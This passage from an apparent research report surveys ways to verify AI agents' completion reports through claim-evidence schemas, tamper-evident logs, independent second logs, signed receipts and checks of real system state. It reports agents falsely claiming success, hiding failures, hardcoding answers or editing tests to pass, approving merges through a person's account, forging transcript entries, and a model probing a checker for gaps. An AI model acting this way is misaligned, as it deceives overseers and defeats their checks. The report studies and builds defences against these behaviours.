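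The operator still has to decide which claims the report must include. If the agent chose, it might report the tests and the pull request and leave out the PDF. Here, the operator would take the list from the issue and the company's rules: the web page, the PDF export, the full test suite and the pull request. An agent that had not run the full suite would have to mark that item as not done.

### Four designs and their results

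Several designs from 2026 put parts of this approach into software. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that turns a session log into a map from conclusions to evidence. In *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026), claims about code expire when the code changes. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a format that sorts claims by the kind of support they have. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents Sauron, a program that checks finished tasks against a list of criteria.

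| Design | What it stores with a claim | How it checks the claim | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEDGER (Kim and colleagues) | Links to the actions, files and tests behind it | A person follows the links | Two example sessions, no measurements |
| Assay (Tiwari and colleagues) | A fingerprint of the code, the command that ran and its result | A program checks whether the evidence is current and plausible, and whether someone else accepted it | Simulated edits and scripted attacks, without AI models |
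| Pramāṇa (Kadaboina) | The kind of support, the source and the source's fingerprint | A program consults the source again, and a model may judge some kinds of claim | Tests of the format and the software, none with working agents |
| Sauron (Sanayei and colleagues) | The type of evidence and its exact location | A program compares exact values, and a model judges the rest | 2,586 criteria that people had judged, and 637 pairs of runs with and without a planted fault |

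LEDGER runs alongside OpenAI's coding agent Codex and copies the session's log. A model then groups the entries into a map of steps, joined by links such as "uses", "checked by" and "supports", so a reviewer can start at the final claim and work backwards. In one example, an agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library. The first version passed its tests, but the agent then found a case they did not cover, corrected the function, added a test and ran the tests again. The final report mentioned one passing run, while the map showed which run had covered which behaviour.

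Kim and colleagues do not measure whether reviewers find more false claims with the map than without it. They also warn that the model can draw the links wrongly. A reviewer can therefore use a "supports" link to find the original entry, but still has to read it.

Assay deals with claims that were true when the agent made them but may no longer be. Each claim carries a fingerprint of the code it covers and of everything that code depends on. If the invoice code uses a shared date library, a claim about the invoice tests expires when the library changes, but not when an unrelated login page does.

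To find out how much rechecking this causes, Tiwari and colleagues simulated edits to five public code collections. When four parts of the code changed at once, the share of claims that expired ranged from 7.9% in one collection to 81.9% in another. A simpler rule, under which a claim expires only when its own part of the code changes, would have missed 23% to 68% of the claims that needed rechecking. Assay can also miss some, because it finds dependencies by reading import statements and doesn't recognise every kind.

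Assay also determines which claims a change requires. A small change needs passing tests for the parts it touches. A change with wide effects also needs tests for everything it affects, a scan for passwords left in the code, and a person's approval. It blocks the merge unless every required claim is current and has been accepted by someone other than the claim's author, so an agent can't get a change through by leaving out an inconvenient claim.

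In 12 scripted scenarios, this gate eventually passed the 3 honest changes and blocked all 9 faulty or dishonest ones. In one of the nine, a script broke the code, removed the test that would have caught the error, ran the remaining tests and got approval from a careless reviewer. The gate still blocked the merge because fewer tests had run than before. No language model took part, and the people who designed the checks also wrote the attacks. The result shows that the checks work as designed, but provides little evidence of how well they would stop a capable agent looking for a way past them. For instance, the gate counts tests without identifying them, so an agent could presumably get past it by deleting one test and adding an empty one. Tiwari and colleagues plan to track individual tests.

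Kadaboina's format requires the agent to state what kind of claim it is making, because different kinds need different checks. For a measurement, the agent refers to a recorded value, and for a citation, to a passage in a source. For an inference, it lists the premises and the rule that connects them, and for an analogy, it names a similar earlier case. Kadaboina calls all of these attestations, but they are not status attestations, because the agent itself writes them.

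For a measurement or a citation, a program fetches the source and compares it with the claim. The source's fingerprint shows whether anyone has changed it since. An inference or an analogy may need a language model to judge it, and the model's answer can differ between runs. The possible outcomes are verified, rejected and unverifiable, which closely match the three verdicts Zhao and colleagues define.

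Kadaboina used a program to check every state that small versions of the design could reach, and it found no violation of the format's rules in 38,563 states. The software also passes its 84 tests. Neither result shows that agents report more truthfully when they use the format. Kadaboina also tried the main alternative, asking language models for a verdict. On 100 programming problems, a majority vote of three models caught 98% of the planted bugs but flagged 27 of the 100 reference solutions. Some of those flags were right, because the reference solutions had faults that their tests missed. Kadaboina does not present this trial as evidence for Pramāṇa.

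Sauron has the strongest evaluation of the four. It starts from a list of criteria that a finished task should meet, not from the agent's report. A model searches the action trace and the final state of the files and data, then proposes claims relevant to each criterion. Each claim includes a type of evidence and its exact location. If the location holds an exact value, a program compares it with the claim. Otherwise, a separate model is given only the claim and the cited passage, and checks whether the passage supports the claim. Sauron rejects any claim whose source it cannot find, and it records the evidence behind each verdict.

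In one example, a user asked an agent to track February's spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replied only that it had updated the report. The saved report listed the Amazon total as $1,147, but the account data the agent had retrieved showed $1,832.48. A checker could find this error only by comparing the report with the trace.

Sanayei and colleagues ran the checker Sauron on 2,586 criteria from 100 personal-assistant tasks. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed failures and false alarms. Sauron scored 0.96, and the best of four other checkers scored 0.92. In a second test, Sauron caught 97% of planted faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the matching clean runs. Two other checkers that also received the full trace caught 74% and 84% of the faults.

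Access to the trace improved Sauron's score more than checking individual claims did. On a smaller set of criteria, the score fell by 0.15 without the trace and by 0.03 without the claim checks. An operator with a limited budget should get a usable trace first. All the test tasks came from one agent, Claude Opus 4.8, doing one kind of work, so the scores may not carry over to coding.

Sauron does not accept an empty search result as proof that something did not happen, and it limits any claim that a tool call was not made to the recorded calls. However, it has no undecidable verdict, so if the evidence for a criterion is missing, it counts the criterion as unmet and adds a marker. That may be reasonable for grading, but an operator who ignored the marker would treat a lost log as a failed task.

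### What the fields cannot settle

Some claims depend on what a word means. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a rule that an email must not disclose identifying information. A complete record would contain every word the agent sent, but somebody would still have to judge whether those words identify anyone. Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 criteria on which Sauron disagreed with the human judges. In all but three, the disagreement was about how to read the criterion rather than what the evidence showed. More precise criteria would prevent some of these disputes, but a claim such as "the new code is easy to maintain" will always need judgement.

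An operator can give that judgement to a model, though models are weakest where the evidence is incomplete or mixed. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) tested how well a model could judge whether a set of evidence supported a claim, contradicted it, failed to settle it or was mixed. On 2,335 written claims from fact-checks, climate debates and science, the model was right 67.6% of the time. Its F1 score was 0.73 for supported claims and 0.79 for contradicted ones, but 0.60 where evidence was missing and 0.29 where it was mixed. A model may do better on agents' reports, because test output is usually easier to interpret than evidence about the climate. Still, the operator has reason to check a sample of the model's verdicts by hand, especially verdicts that the evidence is sufficient.

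Records alone may not confirm a claim about a cause. Suppose the agent reports that a time-zone setting caused the wrong invoice dates. The records can confirm that the agent changed the setting and that the date tests passed afterwards, but another edit in the same commit may have fixed the dates. To find out, someone could restore only the old setting and see whether the wrong dates return. Pramāṇa can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises under a stated rule, but not whether the rule is right. Putting the observation and the explanation in separate claims keeps a wrong explanation from discrediting a real repair.

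The fields also can't guarantee that a source is genuine. Kadaboina acknowledges that someone could fabricate a source at an address they control and cite it accurately. An agent could similarly write a file of made-up test results and cite it, and the claim would pass because the fingerprint would match.

Finally, an agent may learn to fill in the form without doing the work. Guo and colleagues found that agents concealed failures more often when they had to follow a fixed output format, and a claim schema is such a format. None of the four evaluations includes an agent trained to get past the checks. Some checks are also easy to pass. In Pramāṇa, an analogy that records no similarity score counts as verified if the comparison produces any score, so Kadaboina advises regulated users to require a recorded score. In Assay, a weak set of tests can pass if the reviewer accepts it.

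One defence is to let the agent write as few of the fields as possible. Software can record the commit, command, time and number of tests instead. Assay records its evidence this way and signs each entry with a secret key, but an agent that can read the key can forge entries.

The agent still has to state what it left unchecked and how confident it is. The form should accept "not checked" as an answer, since an agent that must enter a result for every item can't truthfully report the ones it didn't check. A checker can then compare the answer with the trace, as in OverclaimBench.

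## Action logs: what they must contain and who must write them

A checker who compares a report with the action log needs enough detail in each entry to tell whether a claim is true, and some reason to believe that no entries are false or missing. Better software can supply the detail, but whether the checker can trust the entries depends on who wrote them.

### What each entry must record

The table lists the fields an entry needs, with examples from the agent's work on the invoice dates.

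| Field | Example | Claim that nobody can check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The command line, the file editor or GitHub's merge function | "I ran the tests" (the agent may only have opened the test file) |
| Arguments that determine the effect | The exact test command, or the branch the agent pushed to | "I pushed the fix to pull request 212" |
| Result | The full output and the exit code, a number that signals success or failure | "All 41 date tests pass" |
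| Correlation identifier | A code that appears in both the agent's entry and GitHub's record of the same action | "The test run on GitHub is the one I started" |
| Model and harness versions | The exact release of each | "The agent that did this work is the one you are assessing" |
| Permission in force | The version of the approval rule, and the approval itself if the rule required one | "I was allowed to merge this" |

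Arguments are easy to leave out because an entry looks complete without them. When the agent pushed its work to the wrong place and reported "Done", a log that recorded only a successful push would have seemed to confirm the report. Zhao and colleagues found this gap in a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not its arguments, such as an email's recipient.

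The versions matter because a permission gate uses an agent's past record to decide what it may do next. If the company changes models halfway through the month, a log without versions mixes the results of two agents. Zhao and colleagues would also record the versions of the tool descriptions and of controls such as the approval step.

The log must also record the permissions the agent had when it acted, because they may have changed since. The agent at Bashi AI lifted the approval requirement and then restored it, so anyone who checked only the setting the next day would have found nothing wrong.

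### Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints

Suppose the log has one entry for an edit, one for a test run and one for a push. To protect them, software computes the first entry's fingerprint, also called a hash, and copies it into the second entry. It then computes the second entry's fingerprint, with the copied code included, and puts that into the third. The result is a *hash chain*. If H is the function that computes fingerprints, eₙ is the content of entry n and hₙ is its fingerprint, then

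hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone later changes the test result in the second entry, that entry's fingerprint will no longer match the copy in the third. To hide the change, they would have to recompute every later fingerprint, which a computer can do quickly.

A *signature* stops outsiders from doing this. The log's writer signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. An outsider cannot sign the recomputed entries, but the log's owner still can.

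A *checkpoint* also limits the log's owner. It is a signed statement of the log's number of entries and latest fingerprint, and another party keeps a copy. If the owner then rewrites an old entry, the log no longer matches the checkpoint.

A checkpoint can also reveal missing entries at the end of a log. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) explains that a chain exposes a deletion between two entries but still looks valid if its last ten entries are removed. If the log has grown since the checkpoint, the old fingerprint should still appear at its old position. A mismatch doesn't show whether someone deleted entries, signed two versions of the log or made a mistake. An owner who has the only copy of the checkpoint can withhold it along with the missing entries.

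The chain also fixes the order of the entries. Timestamps can't do this reliably, because the signer chooses them. A claim that the tests ran after the last edit should therefore rest on the entries' positions in the chain.

In a long log, a tree of fingerprints makes a single entry quicker to check. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that records agents' actions this way on a user's own computer. In a log of 10,000 entries, the proof that one entry belonged to the log was 448 bytes, the size of 14 fingerprints. Another short proof shows that a newer log extends an older one without changing it. Zhang built and tested the system alone, and does not claim that it stops someone with full control of the computer, who could rebuild the whole tree.

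All these methods protect the log's *integrity*, meaning that nobody changed the entries after the writer recorded them. They don't establish its *completeness*, meaning that the writer left nothing out, or show that the entries are true. *Hearsay* added a hash chain to the log of Aider, a coding harness, and then made Aider falsify its log as it ran. Aider left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28.

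Entries can also go missing without any tampering. SWE-agent, another widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but its saved record contains neither the reply nor the refusal. *Hearsay* ran SWE-agent unmodified with GPT-5.5 and found that in 19 of 28 runs the record lacked some of the model's tool calls, with no sign that anything was missing.

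### Two histories that leave the same log

Suppose the company claims that a person approved every merge the agent made in September. The agent may have merged only pull requests 201 and 202, both with approval. Or it may also have merged 203 without approval and left that merge out of its log.

The agent's log is the same in both histories, so a checker who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so only "undecidable" avoids an error in both.

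Zhao and colleagues generalise this argument in a formal model. It makes these assumptions:

- The audited party (the agent and its team) writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out actions, but it never records an action that it did not take.
- Independent writers accurately record everything that passes through them, and the audited party can't alter or forge their records.
- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.

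A checking rule is sound if it supports only true claims and contradicts only false ones. Within this model, one can prove that a sound rule can support a claim about all of an agent's actions only under certain conditions.

The *coverage* condition requires evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation. Suppose the agent could always commit one more violation without changing any independent record that the rule uses. Then the rule can't support the claim without risking error, even when the claim is true. The agent could have committed such a violation and left it out of its log, which would make the claim false but leave the rule with the same records.

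The *authorization* condition applies when a policy requires a person to approve each action together with its important arguments, such as the exact version to merge. The independent records must then show that approval. Without it, the rule can't distinguish the honest history from one in which the agent took the same actions and its log contained the same note of approval, but nobody had approved one of them. A person can still approve several merges at once if the record lists each version. Zhao and colleagues prefer this to a separate confirmation for every action, which may lead people to approve without looking.

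Under the *completeness* condition, operators can't substitute signatures for coverage. Leaving a merge out of the log doesn't change the entries the agent signed or any checkpoint of them. Every signature is therefore valid whether or not the merge happened, and the checker still can't tell the two histories apart.

Contradicting the claim still takes only one unapproved merge, provided the record of approvals is complete.

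Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee that a claim can be supported. For instance, if the agent can send code to customers without going through GitHub, complete GitHub records still don't cover all its releases.

The assumption about signed-in accounts failed in practice at Bashi AI, where agents submitted approvals through Manji's account. An operator who wants to rely on approvals has to keep the agent out of people's accounts.

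In a 2026 incident, agents falsified tool calls in their own transcripts, which violates the assumption that the audited party never invents actions. The proofs about supporting a claim still hold, because a log that may contain invented entries is even weaker evidence. But contradicting a claim becomes harder, because an action that appears only in the agent's log may never have happened. The operator would need an independent record of that action too.

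### How well readers and a second log detect false records

*Hearsay* tests whether a careful reader can spot a false or incomplete log without a second record. It uses five harnesses and fourteen tasks. Eight tasks recreate failures from production software, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding problems. The researchers collected 364 runs using models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI. Three AI models and a group of volunteers then read records of these runs.

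The three models correctly named the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the record, but in no more than 17% when they had only the final code. But each model overstated the share of its cited passages that rested on something other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

To test whether readers notice tampering, the researchers made one change in each of 115 records by removing, rewriting or adding an item. They refined the method until a strong model could not identify the altered copies even when shown the originals, so the results apply to careful tampering.

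| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Three people, by majority vote | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five clean records. Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 Aider records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected 8 of those 14 and 11 of 14 faithful ones.

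Operators can't rely on their harness to provide a second record. In an audit of sixteen frameworks, thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could use to check the record, and the other three kept only a log that the harness itself writes to. The audit included OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI but not Claude Code, because its source code is not public. An AI model judged each framework and had to quote the relevant code. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the last.

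The researchers therefore built a second log outside the harness. One part relays all messages between the harness and the model and keeps a copy. Another records every program that starts and every file that changes. A comparison program then looks for items that appear in only one log. The harness left out any item that appears only in the outside log, and invented or changed any item that appears only in its own.

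This comparison caught all 28 falsified Aider runs. In the most demanding test, the researchers fixed every rule before collecting any records from runs with GPT-5.5. The program found 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, though it found real omissions by SWE-agent in some of them.

In an earlier test, the program found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records, even with the exceptions the researchers had named in advance. Most of these false alarms came from a run's final tool output, which the harness never sends back to the model. Further exceptions reduced the false alarms to 1, but the researchers wrote some of those exceptions after reading the records. An operator who builds a similar system will probably need to adjust it to their harness before trusting its alarms.

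The researchers made a harness change failing test results to passing ones before either the model or the outside log received them, so the messages copied into the log were also false. But the log's record of programs and files included the test program's exit code, which exposed the falsification in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change.

The researchers also gave an AI model the comparison rules and the outside log, and asked it to add false items that the program would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a sentence from the record succeeded, because the program checked only whether the sentence had occurred. After the researchers added a rule that each sentence could count only once, all 50 attempts in the next round failed.

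These were small tests, with runs of at most seven minutes, and the researchers ran both the harnesses and the outside log. A company that did the same could alter both, so its outside log would be an independent record only if another party held a copy. The model's provider may have one. The researchers retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all exactly matched the outside log.

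A reliable second log doesn't establish that the agent's statements are true. If the agent writes that the PDF shows the right date, the log proves only that the agent wrote this.

### Comparing declared purposes with effects

A log can also show whether an agent did what it said it was about to do. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which an agent has to give a type and a reason before each shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system). Three of the seven types are read-only: collecting information, testing a hypothesis and verifying finished work. The other four cover setting up, making a lasting change, undoing a change and cleaning up.

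The harness compares the files before and after the command. If the agent declared the command read-only but a file changed, the harness records a contradiction. It also flags any change to a protected file, such as a test, whatever type of command the agent declared. The log is stored where the agent cannot write.

Bobadilla and colleagues tested this on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. An agent can pass the tests only by cheating, either by changing them or by tailoring its code to them. Two models with freely available weights, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, completed 400 runs and cheated in 49.

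The log revealed the cheating in 44 of these 49 runs, but in all 44 the agent had disclosed it in its stated reasons. One agent wrote that it was adding "a hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests." Two people judged whether the reasons disclosed the cheating. Comparing types with effects produced a contradiction in only 3 runs, and the agents had already disclosed the cheating in those.

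The comparison caught so few partly because agents mostly changed code with the file editor, and the harness, not the agent, assigns the type of those actions. Asking the agent for the type would extend the check to these edits. But an agent that tailors its code to a faulty test could still truthfully declare a lasting change, because the type shows whether an action changes files, not whether the change is legitimate.

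An agent may also give less candid reasons if they affect its permissions. In this experiment, the harness's findings had no consequences for the agent. An operator could use the stated reasons to decide which actions to inspect, but a harmless reason should not count as evidence that an action was harmless. The paper doesn't report how often the comparison found contradictions in honest runs, so an operator can't yet estimate how many false alarms to expect.

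### What signed receipts assert

Several proposals would give each action a signed record, called a receipt, that people outside the company could verify without access to its systems. Toraman's format is one of the most explicit about what a receipt proves. Each receipt contains the action, the kind of party behind it (such as a human) and the decision to allow, refuse or carry it out, and can also identify the policy. The signature shows that the holder of a particular key issued the record and that nobody has changed it since.

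Suppose the agent's harness issues a receipt for merging pull request 212, with the decision marked "EXECUTED". In Toraman's format, this means only that the harness sent or attempted the request. GitHub may have refused it. Even if GitHub reported success, the new code may not have reached customers. Toraman treats prior approval, the outcome another system reports and the real-world effect as separate claims, each needing its own evidence.

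A receipt marked "HUMAN" doesn't identify anyone or prove that a named person approved this exact merge beforehand. Toraman also forbids reporting that no approval exists just because the checker received no acceptable evidence of it.

A receipt also can't reveal an action that has no receipt. Toraman's format lets companies submit receipts to a public log run by someone else, which makes the receipts harder to change later. A company could still submit only some of its receipts. It could also show different histories to different people, unless somebody monitors the public log and compares its versions.

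Other formats record different parts of an action. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes a format for recording decisions to allow or refuse access to a tool. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) proposes a format that records whether a call succeeded and how long it took, and allows the caller to sign the same record. A second signature can provide independent support only if the signers answer to different parties, because a company that controls both keys can sign a false receipt twice.

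*Agent Action Receipts* (Sahu, 2026) lists several overlapping proposals for signed or chained records. These are drafts by individuals, not agreed standards. A company that adopts one now may have to convert its logs later, so it makes sense to decide what the logs must contain and who must write them before choosing a format.

### Privacy, storage and access

A log detailed enough to check claims will also contain sensitive material. For example, a command's output may include a password or a customer's address. Toraman forbids raw prompts, tool arguments and secrets in receipts, which contain fingerprints of the arguments instead. A checker who already has the original arguments may be able to confirm that they match a fingerprint, but cannot read the arguments from the fingerprint alone. A company that expects disputes about the arguments therefore has to keep the originals.

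Fingerprints also don't hide values that are easy to guess. If a receipt contains the fingerprint of an invoice amount, anyone can compute the fingerprints of likely amounts until one matches. Using a secret key to compute the fingerprint prevents this, except by people who have the key. Even then, agent names and timestamps can reveal who was working on what and when. The company should decide how to handle these risks before it sends anything to a public log, because it cannot delete entries afterwards.

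Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second record keep only the fields needed for the verdict, and that the company limit who can read it and how long it is kept. For the approval claim, GitHub's record would need to show the merge, the version, the approver and the time, but not the whole conversation with the agent. The company may have to keep some logs for legal reasons.

The amount of storage a second log needs depends on how the harness writes its own log. *Hearsay* calculates that its outside log needed to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked. The log actually took up 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrote their entire record at every step and the researchers kept every version. Logging can add little delay. Zhang measured a median of less than 1.3 milliseconds per action for PunkGo, though on a different kind of log.

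The second log is worth keeping only if access controls stop the agent from reaching the model or the internet by a route the log doesn't cover. In the *Hearsay* runs with GPT-5.5, the logging software was the only way out of the test environment, and no other outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. The two parts of the second log used separate database accounts, and the harness could not write to either part.

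The checker and any outside auditor the company expects to convince need to read both logs. The agent doesn't need to read them, and an operator has good reason to withhold the rules and the outside log from it, because the model that attacked the comparison program found the program's gap after receiving them.

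## Confirming reported status independently of the agent

Even a perfect log of the invoice job doesn't establish whether the PDF has the right date. To check, someone has to look at something other than the agent's words. An operator can do this in several ways.

### Five methods, from strongest to weakest

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the real state of the affected system | A success condition and access to the system | The actual value, such as the date on an invoice | The effect hasn't happened yet, or the condition covers too little |
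| Get a record from the receiving party | An identifier, such as a pull request number | Evidence of what arrived, and when | The right thing can arrive with the wrong content |
| Rerun tests the agent didn't write | The exact version of the work and a protected copy of the tests | Pass, fail or no result | The tests don't exercise what the report claims |
| Have a separate model read the trace | The report and the action trace | A verdict on each claim, with evidence | The trace lacks the evidence, or the model misreads it |
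| Ask the agent to check itself | Whatever the agent already has | A second statement from the same source | The agent repeats its mistake |

This order suits claims about results. For a claim about what the agent did, such as "I ran the full test suite", the trace is better evidence because the finished software is no help.

In the merge example, the colleague checks the real state by building an invoice and looking at the date. GitHub is the receiving party, and its run of the full suite is the rerun. A second model could compare the report with the trace, which shows only the date tests being run. Finally, the manager could ask the agent whether it is sure, which is easy but provides almost no evidence.

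### Reading the state of the system

One person tried the strongest method on browser agents and described the results in a forum post. Two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, each attempted four small web tasks 20 times, for a total of 160 runs. When the agent stopped, the harness checked the page against a success condition that the experimenter had set beforehand and never shown to the agent.

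Both models logged in to a practice site correctly every time. On the other three tasks, they falsely claimed success in 91 of 120 runs, and the hidden check caught every false claim. No agent reported a failure, although five runs reached the step limit without a conclusion. In an earlier run, a third model logged in and then clicked the logout link. When the login link reappeared, the model cited it as evidence that it was logged in.

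The agents could report some failures. When the experimenter cut off the session halfway through the login task, Mistral Small reported this in 18 of 20 runs. One person wrote the tasks, the harness and the checks, and nobody else has repeated the experiment, so the rates deserve little weight. The experiment does show how an operator can find no admitted failure in 160 reports and still not know whether the tasks succeeded.

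*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) compares rules for accepting an agent's report in 56 trials. Accepting the report unchecked led to 21 false completions, while reading the state at the moment of the report led to one. In trials with faults, accepting the report unchecked led to 37 false completions out of 56, and reading the state led to none.

A state check can still inspect the wrong place. A form may show the correct value before anyone presses "Save", so the checks in *ComponentBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that use graphical interfaces, wait until the agent has committed the change. Each task also lists similar but incorrect states that the checks must reject. *StateAct* (2026) describes a checker that starts when the agent declares a task finished. It receives only the original instruction and read-only access to the machine, not the agent's history or explanation.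 The checker has to find the file or database that the task names, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. If it finds a gap, it sends the agent back to work, up to three times.

That checker would have to open the invoice PDF rather than rely on a text file in which the agent had written "PDF date verified."

### Records from the receiving party

Reviewers can check GitHub's record to see whether pull request 212 contains commit 4e7b. Similarly, if the live service had reported which version it was running, reviewers would have seen that the agent had called an old version healthy. Yang and colleagues recommend that reviewers ask whether a piece of evidence belongs to the named object and version, because a real success with a different object or version is easy to mistake for the one they need.

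Such a record shows only that the work arrived. GitHub accepts a pull request whether or not the date in it is right.

### When a passing test doesn't establish completion

GitHub's own test run is better evidence than the agent's account of its tests, provided the agent hasn't edited the tests in the same pull request. An operator can avoid that problem by using the tests from the main branch. But even if the unedited tests pass, they may not confirm the agent's claim.

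In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) examined 118 attempts by two coding models to repair 31 software problems. One problem was in Django, a framework for building websites. Programs often hold output and send it in batches, and a flush command sends whatever is waiting. The flush command in Django's output wrapper didn't work, and the task was to fix it.

The model Qwen3-Coder instead changed the write command to flush the output after every write, and left the flush command broken. The official test writes some text, gives the flush command, writes more text and then checks whether any flush occurred. It passed because the writes had caused flushes. The other official tests that Gao had selected also passed. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes and then gave only the flush command, no flush followed. The repair also introduced a new error for outputs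 that accept text but have no flush command.

The other model, Devstral Small 2, repaired the flush command properly. Let T be the test's results on the original code, the model's repair and the official repair, and let O be 1 if the flush command works and 0 if it doesn't. Then

T(Qwen) = T(Devstral) = (fail, pass, pass), but O(Qwen) = 0 and O(Devstral) = 1.

Any rule based only on T must classify both repairs the same way, so it is wrong about one of them. A checker who reads only the agent's log has the same problem when two different histories produce identical entries.

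The invoice fix could go wrong in this way too. Suppose a test produces the web page and the PDF together, then checks that the corrected date appears somewhere in the output. The test would pass even if only the web page had been fixed. It has to check the PDF separately to support the claim about the PDF.

Other cases in Gao's study concern tests that never started. One agent claimed a fix although neither of the two requested test suites had produced a result. Its edit had broken code that the test program needed. Gao classes such a result as unknown, not as a failure of the feature under test. A helper script from another project could report that all tests were clean when npm, the tool that launches them, was missing. A checker should therefore confirm that the named tests ran before reading their result.

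A narrow selection of tests can also miss damage elsewhere. In another Django task, Qwen fixed one kind of sorting and passed all six final checks, but it broke the sorting of related records. Existing tests outside the selection caught the error, so the invoice company has good reason to require the full suite.

Gao chose tasks likely to reveal these mechanisms, so the study doesn't show how often passing tests mislead. Ordinary, broader testing already caught several of the faults. The flush repair is more worrying because it passed every official test Gao selected.

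### A separate model reading the trace

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to find false or unsupported claims in coding agents' reports. It uses GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. It receives the complete report and the records from before the agent wrote it, but nothing from afterward, such as a user's complaint. FaithDetector picks out the checkable claims and compares them with the records, using the error categories from earlier in the study as a guide. It then gives a verdict on each claim, with its evidence and reasons.

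For the baseline, Yang and colleagues gave the same model the same material and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They ran both methods on 419 reports from real coding sessions and scored the methods on the 2,356 claims that human annotation had settled, which came from 409 of the reports. The counts in the table are derived from the published percentages.

| Result | FaithDetector | Baseline |
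|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Precision: share of alarms that were right | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall: share of bad claims caught | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Bad claims caught, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Bad claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| False alarms | 42 | 78 |

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for bad claims (88.91% for FaithDetector) and one for sound claims (97.21%). The high score on sound claims raises the average, so recall on bad claims is more useful to an operator who mainly worries about missing them. FaithDetector missed about one in eight.

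In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the saved code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector caught the difference, which the baseline missed. In another report, an agent said that an installation command had created a particular file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file afterwards, but the annotators accepted it because the command normally creates that file.

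These scores measure FaithDetector's agreement with careful human readers of the same session records, not with the software's actual behaviour. One author annotated the claims from the records, and another verified the annotations. Nobody could rerun the work, because the transcripts don't contain enough to restore the original environments. The scoring excludes claims that the records couldn't settle, although an operator would still have to deal with them. Yang and colleagues warn that the annotations may share errors with the detector. FaithDetector is also untested on private company code.

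Apparent effort can mislead a model that reads traces. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, model judges treated longer and more complex action sequences as evidence of success, even where agents had only read data and changed nothing. Gao found that when models interpreted records of test runs, all 122 verdicts they delivered were correct, but 16 of the responses misreported facts and another 11 claimed more than the evidence allowed. An operator who scores a checker only on its verdicts would miss those 27 flawed responses.

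### The agent checking itself

An agent that reviews its own work can catch real mistakes, and there's no reason to discourage it, but treating its final assurance as confirmation is a problem. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examines 45 failed agent runs, 35 of which ended with a final report. In all 35 reports, the agent claimed to have verified every requirement.

In three of those runs, the agent noticed a discrepancy during its own checks but blamed it on something else, such as its test setup. The grader later failed the work on the same item the agent had dismissed. The agents also had to invent their own standard of success, because no harness provided the grader's. One agent, working on a console's hardware design, reached a perfect match by comparing frame 60 of its own model with frame 40 of the design's output.

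Telling an agent more about its individual actions only slightly reduces false claims of completion, because a task can fail even when each action succeeds. *RUIBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots, reports that agents claimed completion in 87.5% of failed attempts. When the software told the agent which actions had failed, the share fell to 81.2%. Automatic retries lowered it to 75.0% but did not raise the success rate.

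### Independence has several parts

A check's independence depends on who or what performed it, who chose the standard, who controls the accounts and what the checker has read. People often call a check independent just because a different program or person performed it. The table describes four checks on the invoice fix in terms of these factors.

| Check | Who chose the success condition | Who ran the check | Who holds the credentials | Shared model or context |
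|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own date tests | The agent, if it wrote them | The agent | The agent | Both |
| GitHub's run of the full suite | The company's developers, unless the agent changed the tests | GitHub | The company's administrators | Neither |
| A second model reading the trace | The operator | The operator's software | The operator | The trace, and possibly the model |
| A colleague opening the PDF | The engineer who wrote the issue | The colleague | The colleague, if the agent can't use the account | Neither, unless the colleague relies on the agent's summary |

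A weakness in one column can undo strengths in the others. At Bashi AI, the company set the approval rule and GitHub enforced it, but agents could approve changes through the technical lead's account. The colleague in the last row works for the company that wants faster merging. That may be acceptable for an internal decision, but an outside auditor would have reason to want more independence.

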